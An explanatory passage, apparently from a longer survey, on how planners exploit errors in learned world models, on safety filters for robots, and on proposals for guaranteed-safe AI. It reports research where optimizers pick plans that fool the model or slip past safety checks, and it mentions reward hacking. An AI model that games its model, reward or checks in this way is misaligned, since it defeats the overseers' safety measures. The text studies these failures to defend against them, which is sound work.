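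They tested thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. Some used JEPA-WM, another released latent world model, or MPPI, a relative of the cross-entropy method that gives better-scoring samples more weight. Seven combinations lost a substantial share of the problems they had solved:

| World model | Task | Planner | Solved in some round | Lost by the final plan | Adversarial rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
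| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 111 | 75 | 68% |
| DINO-WM | Wall | Cross-entropy | 122 | 64 | 52% |
| LeWorldModel | Reacher (two-jointed arm) | Cross-entropy | 137 | 64 | 47% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 110 | 35 | 32% |
| LeWorldModel | Cube (arm moves a cube) | MPPI | 151 | 25 | 17% |
| LeWorldModel | Cube | Cross-entropy | 152 | 25 | 16% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | Cross-entropy | 104 | 15 | 14% |

The other six lost at most 8 percent, and two of them lost nothing. So a long search doesn't always do harm, but neither the predicted cost nor a normal success rate with replanning shows when it does.

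### Why more candidates can mean worse plans

A made-up example shows how a planner can fail even when its model is almost always right. Suppose 2 percent of random plans reach the goal, and the model correctly predicts a cost of 1 for them. Another 0.1 percent fail, but the model wrongly predicts a cost of 0.2. The rest fail, and the model correctly predicts a high cost. The model is therefore right about 99.9 percent of plans. The planner samples plans at random and executes the one with the lowest predicted cost.

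| Plans sampled | Chance that the sample includes a plan the model is wrong about | Chance that the chosen plan reaches the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 18% |
| 100 | 10% | 79% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 37% |
| 9,000 | 99.99% | 0.01% |

Success rises at first because a larger sample is more likely to include a good plan, then falls once the sample is likely to include a bad plan that the model wrongly rates as good. The model is equally accurate in every row. The cross-entropy method can make this worse because each round samples new sequences near the previous round's elites. If one of those elites exploits a model error, the next round samples more sequences near that error.

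Tian and colleagues saw this shift on Wall when they executed 50 candidates from a single round. In round 10, an average of 85 percent of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. By round 20, only 44 percent did, so more than half of the predicted difference the planner used to choose between candidates was model error.

Gradient-based planners have the same problem. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied one in a simulated maze. The true error at the end of the plan fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 steps of the search, but was 23.4 after 90 steps. Meanwhile, the gap between the true and predicted errors nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

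In another test, the model had to pick the best of eight plans, where guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time. It was right 27 percent of the time when the plans came from recordings and 12 percent when they came from long gradient searches. The model could compare ordinary plans better than chance, but not plans that a search had optimized against it. World models are usually measured by their accuracy on recordings, which is a poor guide to their accuracy on the optimized plans that matter most.

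### Limiting the actions, or scoring the predictions

Some exploiting plans use actions more extreme than any in the training data. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (Pham and Bera, 2026) gives an example from the task of pushing a T-shaped block. The cross-entropy method found a plan with a predicted cost of 4.40, lower than the 4.75 for an expert's recorded actions. The plan's largest action was 2.32 times the expert's largest.

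Limiting every action to the range in the recordings is only a partial remedy. On Wall, it reduced the adversarial rate from 52 to 37 percent and raised success from 39 to 52 percent. On Cube, where only 3 percent of the actions were out of range, the adversarial rate stayed at 16 percent and success fell slightly. On a third task, TwoRoom, the limit removed most of the exploiting plans but also reduced success from 77 to 70 percent. The limit can fail because the model can mispredict a sequence even when every action in it is within range.

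A planner could also check the predicted trajectory for signs that something is wrong. Tian and colleagues tested several scores for doing this. On problems that the planner had solved at some point, they measured how well each score separated plans that still worked from plans that now failed. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failing plan scores higher than a randomly chosen working one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

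| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance of the final predicted latent from the training data | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |

The scores do poorly because the search has already optimized what they measure. It keeps plans whose predicted ending resembles the goal, and the goal is an ordinary image, so failing plans have ordinary predicted endings just as working plans do. On Cube, 95 percent of the failing plans had a final predicted latent as close to the training data as a real image's latent.

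Scores based on the actions themselves did a little better on Wall, at up to 0.63, but reached at most 0.56 on Cube.

### Reading the actions back

The predicted trajectory can still be useful if the planner compares it with the actions that were supposed to produce it. Tian and colleagues trained a small network on the recordings to estimate the action between two consecutive latents. During planning, the network estimates the actions from the predicted latents, and the planner penalizes any mismatch with the actions it planned. They call this the *round-trip check* because it goes from actions to latents and back.

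These world models predict one latent for every five actions, which complicates the comparison. If an agent moves right on the first of five steps or on the last, it ends in the same place, so the two latents can't show which it did. In tasks such as Wall, they show only the sum of the five actions. The network therefore estimates the sum, and the mismatch r for a plan of H blocks is

r = (1/H) Σ_t ‖ g(ẑ_t, ẑ_{t+1}) − s(a_t) ‖²

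where g is the network's estimate and s(a_t) is the sum of the planned actions in block t. Suppose a block's planned actions add up to 12, but the predicted latents look like a movement that took a total of 5 in the recordings. The mismatch for that block is 7² = 49.

The planner then minimizes the predicted cost plus λr, with λ set so that both terms vary by similar amounts across the candidates. The check only has to change which plan has the lowest total, not identify every bad plan. In the made-up example above, the bad plan's predicted cost was lower by 0.8. If its mismatch is 3 and the good plan's is 1, any λ above 0.4 reverses the choice.

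On Wall, the check raised the success rate of the final plan from 39 to 76 percent and cut the adversarial rate from 52 to 10 percent. Stopping the ordinary search at its best round gave a success rate of 56 percent on Wall, and sampling three times as many candidates gave 45 percent. With the check, success rose from 64 to 79 percent on Cube and from 56 to 94 percent for MPPI with JEPA-WM. The check added at most 3.1 percent to planning time on the tasks where the researchers measured it.

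For the six combinations with low adversarial rates, the check did not significantly improve success and sometimes seemed to reduce it. With JEPA-WM on the block-pushing task, success fell from 67 to 52 percent. Tian and colleagues therefore recommend first measuring the adversarial rate on about 50 problems and omitting the check when the rate is low. Measuring the rate requires executing plans that may fail, which is easy in a simulator but risky on a robot near people.

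Replanning also hides much of the problem. On Wall, the released settings stop each search after 10 rounds and allow the agent to plan again. The first plan alone succeeded in 54 percent of problems without the check and 66 percent with it. Allowing a second plan raised these rates to 88 and 89 percent. The agent can try again after ending up on the wrong side of a wall, but replanning can't undo damage such as a robot breaking a glass.

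As a different cross-check, Pham and Bera train a decoder to read physical quantities from the final predicted latents, and their planner compares both the latents and these quantities with the goal. Across four tasks, their complete planner succeeded in 94.8 percent of trials, compared with 77.5 percent for the cross-entropy method on the same world model. Their planner also starts from a learned guess and searches by gradient, so the extra comparison may explain only part of the gain.

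Neither cross-check reveals a hazard that the latent omits. If the delivery robot's latent contains only its position, its planned movements agree with its predicted positions on both wet and dry tiles, so the round-trip mismatch is zero even when the glass breaks.

### Recordings with the wrong positions

The high adversarial rate on Wall comes from a mismatch in the recordings between the images and the agent positions stored with them. One unit of action moves the agent two units in the images but only one in the stored positions.

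DINO-WM learned both rates, so it predicted only half of the agent's actual change in position. As a result, the planner chose actions that were too large. The model's error on held-out recordings looked normal, as expected if those recordings contain the same fault.

When Tian and colleagues trained the model further on corrected positions, success rose to 82 percent without the round-trip check, and the adversarial rate fell to 5 percent. The check had achieved 76 percent success without anyone knowing about the fault, which is encouraging because engineers rarely know in advance what is wrong with their data. But the paper's most dramatic result comes partly from a labeling mistake. The fault is specific to the Wall recordings and doesn't account for the losses on Reacher and Cube.

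### Small errors that put plans in the wrong order

A model with a small average error can still lead a planner to choose the wrong candidate. Suppose three plans lead to one-dimensional latents of 1, 2 and 3, and the goal latent is 0. The best plan is the one with the smallest squared distance from the goal, which here is the first.

| | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 | Average squared error | Plan chosen |
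|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True latent | 1 | 2 | 3 | – | 1 |
| Model A predicts | 6 | 7 | 8 | 25 | 1 |
| Model B predicts | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.7 | 3 |

Model A's error is about nine times larger than model B's, but it is the same for every plan, so it leaves their order unchanged. Model B's small errors reverse the order, so the planner chooses the worst plan. A shared error can still lead to a wrong choice. If the goal latent were 7, plan 3 would be best, but model A would favor plan 2.

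Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, split prediction error into the error shared by all candidate plans and the error in predicting how the plans differ. They tested four families of world models on four tasks, executing 300 candidate plans from each of 256 starting points per task. The shared error was larger in 14 of the 16 combinations of model family and task.

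They then used the true outcomes to correct one part of the error at a time. In 6 of those 14 combinations, correcting only the differences between plans produced a better ranking and better elites than correcting only the shared error, even though it left more total error. Results for most of the other combinations were inconclusive. In a separate experiment with LeWorldModel, correcting the shared error worked better on two tasks. So neither correction is always better, and the size of an error is a poor guide to its effect on decisions.

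The same experiments can distinguish prediction errors from flaws in the latent space. Min and colleagues ranked plans for LeWorldModel using the encoded image of each plan's actual end state instead of the predicted latent. On Reacher, this ranking had a correlation of 0.975 with the true physical ranking, compared with 0.464 when they used predicted latents. The latent space therefore contained the necessary information for Reacher, but the dynamics model mispredicted it. On Cube, the correlation was near zero even with the real images, for all five model families they tried. Perfect prediction wouldn't help on Cube, because the distance between latents doesn't indicate how far the cube is from its target.

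Improving these measures didn't reliably improve planning either. One training method reduced LeWorldModel's error in the differences between plans by 8.4 percent on Reacher, but the planner's success rate changed by −2.3 percentage points, with an uncertainty range from −8.1 to 3.5.

A planner can also fail because of when it applies the cost. *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* (Vesessook and Yang, 2026) examined planners that plan many steps ahead but execute only the first few before planning again. The usual cost scores the end of the full plan, which the robot never reaches because it replans first. A plan that starts slowly and then speeds up can score as well as one that makes steady progress. If the robot replans after the slow part, the next plan may start slowly too.

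Scoring the last step the robot actually executes fixed the problem on two standard tasks, and adding a cost at every step fixed it on most of the others. In a harder navigation task with a distant door, planning with the best latent-based cost succeeded only 26.5 percent of the time. Giving the planner intermediate waypoints raised this to between 79 and 93 percent, so the latents were good enough for the task and the failures came from how the planner used them.

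### Any imperfect model reverses some ranking

These experiments leave open whether a sufficiently good model could avoid exploitation altogether. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that, under fairly general conditions, only a model that ranks policies exactly as reality does can avoid it. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Let J(π) be the total discounted reward that a policy π earns in reality, and J′(π) the total that the model predicts. The model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

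J(π) > J(π′) and J′(π′) > J′(π)

In other words, the policy that is better in reality looks worse in the model.

The theorem guarantees that a reversed pair exists under three conditions: the model's ranking of policies differs from their true ranking, neither the predicted values nor the true values are the same for every policy, and the set of available policies includes all small variations of at least one policy.

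The reason is geometric. Suppose a policy has two settings. Raising the first by one unit adds 3 to the real total reward, and raising the second by one unit adds 1, but the model predicts gains of 1 and 3. Raising the first setting slightly and lowering the second by the same amount then changes the real reward by 3 − 1 = 2 per unit, while the model predicts a change of 1 − 3 = −2. The policies before and after this change are a reversed pair, because the one with the higher real reward has the lower predicted reward.

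Such a change exists wherever the direction of steepest improvement differs between reality and the model. The paper proves that if the two directions matched everywhere, all policies would rank the same in reality and in the model, which the first condition rules out.

The theorem still applies when the planner is restricted to the set of all policies whose real value is within any fixed distance of the best, or to nearly deterministic policies. It also covers a mistaken reward function used with correct dynamics, a problem known as reward hacking.

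The theorem doesn't establish how large the reversal is or whether a planner will find it. A model that ranks two nearly equal policies in the wrong order is exploitable by this definition but may still be usable.

### How far ahead a model can plan safely

The paper excludes harmless reversals by counting a reversal only if both differences exceed a tolerance ε. Each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, so setting ε = 1 excludes reversals in which either difference is no more than one step's maximum reward. The *horizon* h = 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, is roughly the number of steps that matter.

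Let δ be the model's worst error, meaning the largest share of probability it assigns to the wrong next states, for any state and action. An existing theorem limits how far the model's value for any policy can be from the real one:

B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

Suppose a reversal larger than ε exists. Adding its two inequalities shows that the model's errors on the two policies sum to more than 2ε. Each error is at most B, so B must be larger than ε. Turning this around, no such reversal exists as long as B ≤ ε. Solving B = ε for h gives the *safe horizon*:

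H = [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2

For a tolerance of 1 and a worst error of 0.01, this is (2 + √400) / 2 = 11. The corresponding discount factor is about 0.91.

The example of a robot on a ledge shows why the limit can't be any higher. The robot earns 1 for every step it stays up and nothing after it falls. One action never causes a fall, and the other carries a 1 percent chance of falling at each step. With a horizon of 11, always taking the safe action is worth 11, and always taking the risky one is worth 11 / (1 + 10 × 0.01) = 10. If the model confuses the two actions, it ranks the risky policy higher by exactly 1, the largest reversal the tolerance allows. With a horizon of 100, the risky policy is worth only about 50, so the same 1 percent error leaves a loss of about half the total reward undetected.

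At a tolerance of 1, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ:

| Worst error δ | Safe horizon |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 101 |
| 0.01 | 11 |
| 0.25 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 |

The last row applies if the model is completely wrong about even one action in one state. Suppose a world has a million state-action pairs, and the model predicts all but one perfectly. Its average error is 0.000001. Putting that number into the formula would give a safe horizon of 1,001, but the formula requires the worst error, which is 1, so the guaranteed horizon is 2.

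This is a worst case. The error does no harm if no policy under consideration reaches the bad state. But a planner compares policies partly by their predicted reward, so a single wrong prediction of high reward can lead it to choose a policy that reaches that state.

The theory has two gaps when applied to latent planners. It assumes that reality and the model share a finite list of states, but an encoder merges states, so the two lists differ. It also covers only hazards that lower the reward, and the delivery robot's broken glasses did not. Even if the engineers add a penalty, the guarantee may not rule out a hazard whose effect on the total reward is smaller than the tolerance.

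### Searching under a safety constraint

The planning experiments so far measured whether an agent reached a goal, and none included a hazard. Wang and colleagues distinguish two ways a planner can fail to avoid a hazard. The cost function may omit the hazard, or it may include the hazard but the model may underestimate it. More search can make these underestimates more harmful.

A planner like SafeDreamer's, for example, searches under a limit on predicted safety cost. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) points out that the basic version of this method treats the cost estimates as perfect. Suppose 10 percent of sampled plans are dangerous shortcuts that earn more reward than any safe plan, and the cost model catches 99 percent of them. Then 0.1 percent of all plans are dangerous and pass the check. A sample of 100 plans has about a 10 percent chance of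 including one. A sample of 9,000 includes nine on average, and the planner chooses one of them because they earn the most reward.

This is the same problem as in the earlier example, with a safety limit in place of a low cost. The danger is greatest when a hazard saves time or effort, as crossing the wet tile does, because a planner will not favor a dangerous plan that earns less reward. Researchers have long tried to allow for such errors. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021), for instance, raises the predicted cost where the model may be wrong.

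*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) directly tests longer searches under a safety constraint. A simulated robot must reach a series of goals without entering marked hazard zones, and an episode ends at the first violation. The robot's sensors measure the distance to nearby hazards, and training pushes the encoder to preserve this distance in the latent state. A barrier function on the latent state then limits how fast the robot may approach a hazard. The planners rank any sequence that breaks this limit below every sequence that respects it.

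Younger ran the cross-entropy method and MPPI with 512 sequences per round and again with 65,536. In the easier of two tasks, the share of episodes with a violation rose from 18 to 26 percent for the cross-entropy method and from 23 to 24 percent for MPPI. In the harder task, the share barely changed. The larger increase is about 9 more failures in 120 episodes, and Younger reports no statistical test of it. The extra search did not improve safety, but the evidence that it made safety worse is weak.

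Most of these violations weren't cases of exploitation, either. Between 93 and 98 percent of each planner's violations came shortly after a plan that the model had predicted would break the constraint. A violation followed within ten steps about once in every 30 steps with such a plan, compared with about once in every 2,000 steps with a plan that respected the constraint in the model.

Exploitation would show up in the remaining violations, which came without such a warning. Across all of Younger's models with a ten-step horizon, the two sampling planners had 11 of these violations in 1,440 episodes with the small samples and 20 with the large ones. The selection effect would produce an increase like this, but the numbers are too small to rule out chance.

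The barrier probably worked well as a warning because the latent contained the distance to the hazards. The planners' main weakness was that they had no fallback, so when they found no acceptable plan, they carried out the least bad one. The lack of a fallback also made an overly strict constraint dangerous. Younger's own planner improves a sampled plan by solving a series of simplified problems with the constraint built in. In the harder task, requiring a distance of 0.1 or 0.2 meters from every hazard reduced the planner's violations from 37 to 13 percent of episodes, but requiring 0.5 meters raised them to 43 percent. At that distance, the planner often found no acceptable plan near the sampled one and had to keep moving anyway.

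## Filters that watch the model's own error

Planners do the most harm where their world model is wrong, so several research groups have built filters that try to detect the model's errors and treat them as dangerous in themselves. Such a filter could stop a robot before a kind of accident that nobody has recorded or labeled. The filter needs a signal that rises with danger, and the hardest test of that signal is a safe state and an unsafe state that have the same latent representation.

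### A car that jumps out of danger

Seo and colleagues trained a world model on images of a simulated car that had to stay out of two regions. The recordings never showed the car inside one of them. When the model predicted a drive into that region, the predicted car jumped to somewhere safe. A safety value learned from such predictions is too high, because entering the region seems to do no harm.

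Their remedy uses an *ensemble*, a group of networks trained for the same job from different random starting points. Each network predicts a probability distribution for the next latent, given the current latent and an action. The networks tend to agree where recordings are plentiful and to disagree where they are scarce. The disagreement is

u = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

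where H is entropy. Subtracting the second term removes randomness that all the networks agree on. The filter adds u to the latent and replaces the classifier's margin ℓ(z) with

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where ε is a threshold and κ a positive constant. The new margin is negative if the classifier recognizes a failure or if the disagreement exceeds ε. The safety value is computed as in the Skittles filter, so the fallback policy also steers away from unfamiliar situations before the robot reaches them.

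Conformal calibration sets the threshold ε using only recordings of familiar situations, because no recordings of unfamiliar ones are available. It therefore limits false alarms but does not bound how many unfamiliar situations the filter misses.

In one test, the training data held 1,000 safe drives and no failures, and the filter recognized 95 percent of the unsafe states. A version that measured only how unusual the predicted latent looked recognized 56 percent, because a prediction in which the car jumps to safety looks ordinary. Raising the threshold by 0.3 lowered the filter's recognition rate from 95 to 43 percent.

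In a harder simulation, a robot arm pulled the middle block out of a stack of three:

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Ran out of time | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

Adding disagreement cut failures by a third, but the filter intervened about five times as often.

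### When all the networks agree

The disagreement depends only on the latent and the action, so it is the same for every state in a fiber, and it can be low for all of them. If the recordings contain enough tilts of both the full and empty rice bottles, every network learns to predict a 50 percent chance of a spill. The average prediction and each single prediction then have an entropy of 1 bit, so u is zero. If the tilt were unfamiliar, half the networks might give a spill a probability of 1 and the other half a probability of 0. The average would still have an entropy of 1 bit, but each single prediction would have an entropy of zero, so u would be 1.

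The subtraction removes the wide spread of each prediction, which is the only trace the merged bottles leave. A filter can use the spread instead, as the fried-egg filter does. When Seo and colleagues tried this on the blocks, failures rose from 20 to 25 percent and timeouts from 8 to 11 percent.

Networks can also agree even when the world has changed since training. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) simulated a car that goes 1.5 times as fast in a slippery zone that was missing from the training data. The ensemble's disagreement was no higher inside the zone than outside it, and the car hit an obstacle when using Seo and colleagues' filter.

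Long predictions cause a different problem, because the networks can come to agree even as the prediction gets worse. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested the type of world model used in the Dreamer agents on 50-step predictions in four simulated tasks. When predictions started from unfamiliar states, the disagreement began high but soon fell to the level of familiar ones, while the error in the predicted body positions kept growing. The predictions had drifted toward latents that were common in training, where the networks agree. The model also predicted more reward than the same actions earned in the simulator.

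Seo and colleagues' safety value keeps the worst margin along a predicted path, so it can preserve an early warning even if the disagreement later falls. But Berger and colleagues also found that errors grew from familiar starting states while the disagreement stayed low throughout, so there was no early warning to preserve.

### Comparing each prediction with what happened

Cao and Bansal's own filter records the model's error after each step, when the new image arrives. It then draws a ball around the next predicted latent, with a radius based on past errors, and uses the lowest safety value in the ball.

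Suppose the predicted latent has a safety value of 0.40, the value falls by 0.30 per unit of distance in the worst direction, and the filter requires a value above 0.15. With a radius of 0.5, the lowest value within that radius is 0.25, so the filter allows the action. With a radius of 1, the lowest value is 0.10, so the fallback policy takes over.

The radius is a quantile of the past errors, and the filter adjusts the quantile after each step:

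α_next = α_now + λ(α − miss)

Here miss is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. Cao and Bansal set the target α to 0.2 and the step size λ to 0.05. The filter starts at the 80th percentile of past errors. A miss lowers α_now by 0.04, which moves the filter to the 84th percentile, and each step without a miss raises it by 0.01. Four steps without a miss therefore offset one miss, so in the long run about a fifth of the errors exceed the radius. A cap on the radius, calibrated from recordings, keeps the search close to latents that could plausibly occur.

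When the simulated car entered the slippery zone, the error jumped, the ball grew, and the filter steered the car away in time. Another adaptive filter, ACoFi, failed. It adjusts its threshold when the safety value differs from its training target, but both came from the same wrong model and stayed consistent with each other.

In a hardware test, a robot arm had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a trash can. The researchers replayed recordings of successful and failed attempts in 480 runs. When they delayed the camera images by ten steps, their filter rescued twice as many failing runs as the best of the other filters. In a simulated task with deliberately mismatched models, Seo and colleagues' filter had the fewest failures, but the arm often stalled because the filter treats every unfamiliar state as a failure.

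Because this filter uses the next image, it can distinguish two states that share a latent if they lead to different latents later. That difference must appear soon enough to prevent a failure. A slippery floor changes the car's motion well before a collision, but there may be no sign that a bottle is full until the rice has spilled onto the table.

A larger ball also doesn't add missing hazards to the safety value. The filter searches the ball for the lowest value, so if the value doesn't account for heat, the search won't either.

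### Hallucinations that look ordinary

Researchers call a plausible-looking prediction that departs from reality a hallucination. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks and tested three warning signals, none of which needs labels:

- how much a predicted latent changes when the model decodes it into an image and encodes that image again
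- how much the prediction shifts during the last steps of generating it
- how much repeated predictions vary with different random noise.

Across 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal's correlation with the quality of the predicted video had an absolute value of about 0.80. Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination comes mainly from a shortage of data. They used the decoding signal to choose which new recordings to make in ten unfamiliar tasks. With 50 recordings per task, the planner's average score rose from 0.276 to 0.325 on a scale from 0 to 1. With recordings of experts, the score was 0.362.

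One of their examples is a case of merged states. Given a maze with an unfamiliar layout, the model can reconstruct the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from its training data. The signal would stay low if the latent decoded to a clean picture of the training maze, because encoding that picture should return much the same latent. In practice the substitution was rarely that clean, and the signal on the unfamiliar tasks averaged 3.86 before retraining and 1.14 after.

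Comparing the reconstruction with the camera image is a more direct test, because the image still shows the real walls. The squared pixel error was roughly a hundred times larger on unfamiliar tasks than on familiar ones. The same comparison might reveal a visible puddle that the latent omits. But the puddle may occupy only a few pixels, and a compressed latent also omits a lot of harmless detail.

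More data helps only if the model makes errors that training can reduce, and the delivery robot's position-only model makes no such errors on the wet tile.

*MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that estimates how far a predicted latent lies from any latent reachable from the current one. It reached an AUROC of up to 0.80 in two navigation tasks. The paper distinguishes predictions that no action could produce from predictions that are possible but wrong for the action taken. The detector targets the first kind, so it provides little basis for catching a model that predicts a bottle will stay clean when it will actually spill, because both outcomes are possible.

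### Planning with room for error

A planner can also allow for model error in advance. Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, do this in four steps:

1. Measure the model error on held-out recordings.
2. Train a network to estimate the shape of the error for each latent and action, and use conformal calibration to set its size.
3. For each plan, compute a *tube*, the set of all latents the robot could reach if every error stays within its bound and the controller keeps correcting.
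4. Accept the plan only if the whole tube lies in a region that a classifier marks as safe and that the calibration data cover.

A total failure probability of δ over T steps allows each step a failure probability of δ/T. With δ = 0.1 and T = 10, each one-step bound has to hold with 99 percent probability, which requires at least 99 calibration examples. Under the theorem, the latents and actions then stay inside the tube for all ten steps with at least 90 percent probability.

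That probability covers only whether the latents stay inside the tube. It does not include the chance that the classifier marks an unsafe latent as safe, which Nath and colleagues calibrate separately. The theorem also requires the errors during operation to be *exchangeable* with the calibration errors, meaning that reordering the combined errors would not change their joint probabilities.

They tested the planner in simulation with 35 random starts and goals per task. The table gives the percentage of runs without a violation:

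| Task and safety limit | Planner with tubes | Same planner without tubes | Filter like the one for the Skittles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-jointed arm: keep a joint within set angles | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cube: keep the gripper below 9 cm | 94% | 31% | 0% |
| Rope held by two arms: avoid an obstacle | 100% | 69% | 37% |

The gains on the cube and the rope are large, although 35 runs without a violation could occur with a true violation rate of about 8 percent. All three limits are on positions or angles that a camera can see.

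Wu and colleagues instead allow for noise in the state estimate. Their set-based check got the drone through the gate in all five runs, while a check on single estimates succeeded in one of five. A simpler remedy, subtracting the same fixed margin from every barrier, succeeded in two of five. Measurement noise changed the barrier for vertical clearance by 0.070 on average and the barrier for the load's swing by only 0.006, so a fixed margin of 0.031 was too small for the first and larger than necessary for the second. Five runs are very few, but the mechanism is plausible because in one of the failed runs, the single-estimate check was still passing unsafe states 0.8 seconds before the collision.

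This method can't recover what the encoder drops, because the filter passes the set of possible states through the encoder before checking it. In the reactor example, suppose engineers know only that the excess heat lies between −0.5 and 0.8. The encoder keeps only the valve's position, so it maps that whole range to a single latent, and the check gives the same answer as it would for a single estimate.

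### Hazards that leave no error

How these signals respond depends on the hazard:

| Hazard | Ensemble disagreement | Observed prediction error | Set around the state estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation missing from the recordings | Usually rises | Rises after a wrong prediction | Does not respond |
| Familiar scene, changed dynamics | Can stay low | Rises once the motion changes | Does not respond |
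| Noisy state estimate | Not designed for it | May rise | Widens with the stated noise |
| Full bottle that looks empty | Can stay low | May rise only at the spill | No help if the latent omits the contents |
| Wet tile that the latent omits | Stays low | Stays at zero | No help |

The error bounds of Nath and colleagues, like ensemble disagreement, depend only on the latent and the action, so for a given action they are the same for all states that map to the same latent.

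The wet tile is the worst case for all of these filters, because every network correctly predicts the robot's next position and the new image matches the prediction. In Cao and Bansal's filter, a run of small errors shrinks the ball, so the filter is least cautious when the glass breaks. The reactor proof shows that even a better signal would not help if the hidden quantity never affects the latent.

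### Bounds fitted on logs and actions chosen by a planner

Even where a hazard produces an error, a bound fitted on logged actions may not hold for the actions a planner selects. Suppose engineers log 950 gentle pushes, with prediction errors below 1 centimeter, and 50 hard pushes, with errors spread evenly between 1 and 5 centimeters. Conformal calibration at the 95 percent level gives a bound of about 1 centimeter, which covers about 95 percent of new pushes if the mix stays the same. But hard pushes are faster, so the planner uses them 60 percent of the time. The bound then covers only the 40 percent of pushes that are gentle, although the model and the physics are unchanged.

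If engineers know how the mix has changed, they can reweight the log. Each hard push gets a weight of 0.60/0.05 = 12, and each gentle push gets 0.40/0.95 = 0.42. To cover 95 percent of the reweighted errors, the bound has to rise to about 4.7 centimeters. Mittal and Gupta (2026) tested this kind of correction in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*. Under their strongest change in states and actions, bounds meant to hold 90 percent of the time held 55.0 percent. Reweighting raised this to 91.0 percent with the true weights and 90.9 percent with learned ones.

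Reweighting works only if the logged data includes examples of what the planner does, and an optimizer can choose actions that are almost never in the log. Suppose a learned safety limit allows speeds up to 1 meter per second, and the fastest plan is always the best. The planner then picks exactly 1 meter per second every time, while the logged speeds vary continuously and almost never equal that number, so no weighting of the log can match the planner's choices. *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (2026) proves this more generally for optimizers that push up against a learned limit. It proposes calibrating on the optimizer's own decisions instead of on random points. In three simulation benchmarks, this method's violation rate was equal to or lower than that of the alternatives in 57 of 62 comparisons.

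Calibrating on the planner's decisions is circular, because a new bound changes those decisions, which in turn change the errors. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) considers a self-driving car among pedestrians who react to how it drives. After each policy change, the method increases the safety distance by a constant times the size of the change. If the calibrated distance is 1 meter, the constant is 2 and the policy changes by 0.1, the new distance is 1.2 meters. The method requires knowing a valid constant, and large policy changes make the safety distance impractical.

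Cao and Bansal's update rule needs neither weights nor such a constant. It works for any sequence of errors, including those caused by a planner, but it controls only the long-run share of misses. With their settings, and before the cap on the radius is applied, that share can differ from the 20 percent target by up to 17/T after T steps. That is up to 17 percentage points after 100 steps, which take less than seven seconds on their robot, and up to 1.7 points after 1,000 steps.

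The cap weakens the guarantee further. With the settings from the tomato experiment, the theorem allows errors to exceed the radius in up to 45 percent of steps, plus 17/T, and this bound holds for at least 75 percent of runs. The theorem also doesn't limit when the misses happen. If a robot makes 990 routine movements and 10 dangerous ones, the filter could miss on all 10 dangerous ones and still meet its target. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the guarantee of another adaptive method also covers only long-run averages.

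The 75 percent figure is based on the assumption that new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs. Cao and Bansal point out that the filter can break this assumption by triggering recovery movements that the calibration runs don't contain.

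## Proposals to guarantee AI safety with a world model and a proof

The filters and planners described so far protect robots from particular accidents. Some researchers also want to use a world model and a proof to keep far more capable AI systems safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of such proposals. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue that tests alone can't provide enough assurance, because testers can miss a failure and conditions can change afterwards. A self-driving car might complete a million test miles safely and then become less safe once human drivers get used to it and drive more aggressively around it.

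### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The proposals share three parts:

- The *world model* predicts what would happen if the AI system produced a given output.
- The *safety specification* describes mathematically which outcomes are acceptable.
- The *verifier* checks whether the AI system, or a single plan it has proposed, meets the specification in the world model. It returns a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

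For the delivery robot, the specification might limit the chance of breaking a glass to 1 in 1,000 per delivery. The verifier would use the world model to compute that chance for each proposed route and reject any route above the limit. Nobody has to understand the network that proposed the route, because the verifier checks the route itself.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The scales run from 0 to 5 for world models, 0 to 7 for specifications and 0 to 10 for verifiers. These are some of the levels:

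| Part | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 1: a trained black-box simulator | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 4: a model proved to be a sound abstraction of physical laws |
| Specification | 2: ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | 4: logical rules whose terms rely on neural networks | 7: everything people might want in every context |
| Verifier | 1: improvised tests | 4: automated search for inputs that cause failures | 9: a proved upper limit on the failure probability |

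The latent world model behind the Skittles filter belongs at level 1, and a rule that relies on a trained failure classifier belongs at about level 4. Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. But engineers could run a level 9 verifier on a level 1 model, and the result could be a correct proof about a latent that omits the hazard.

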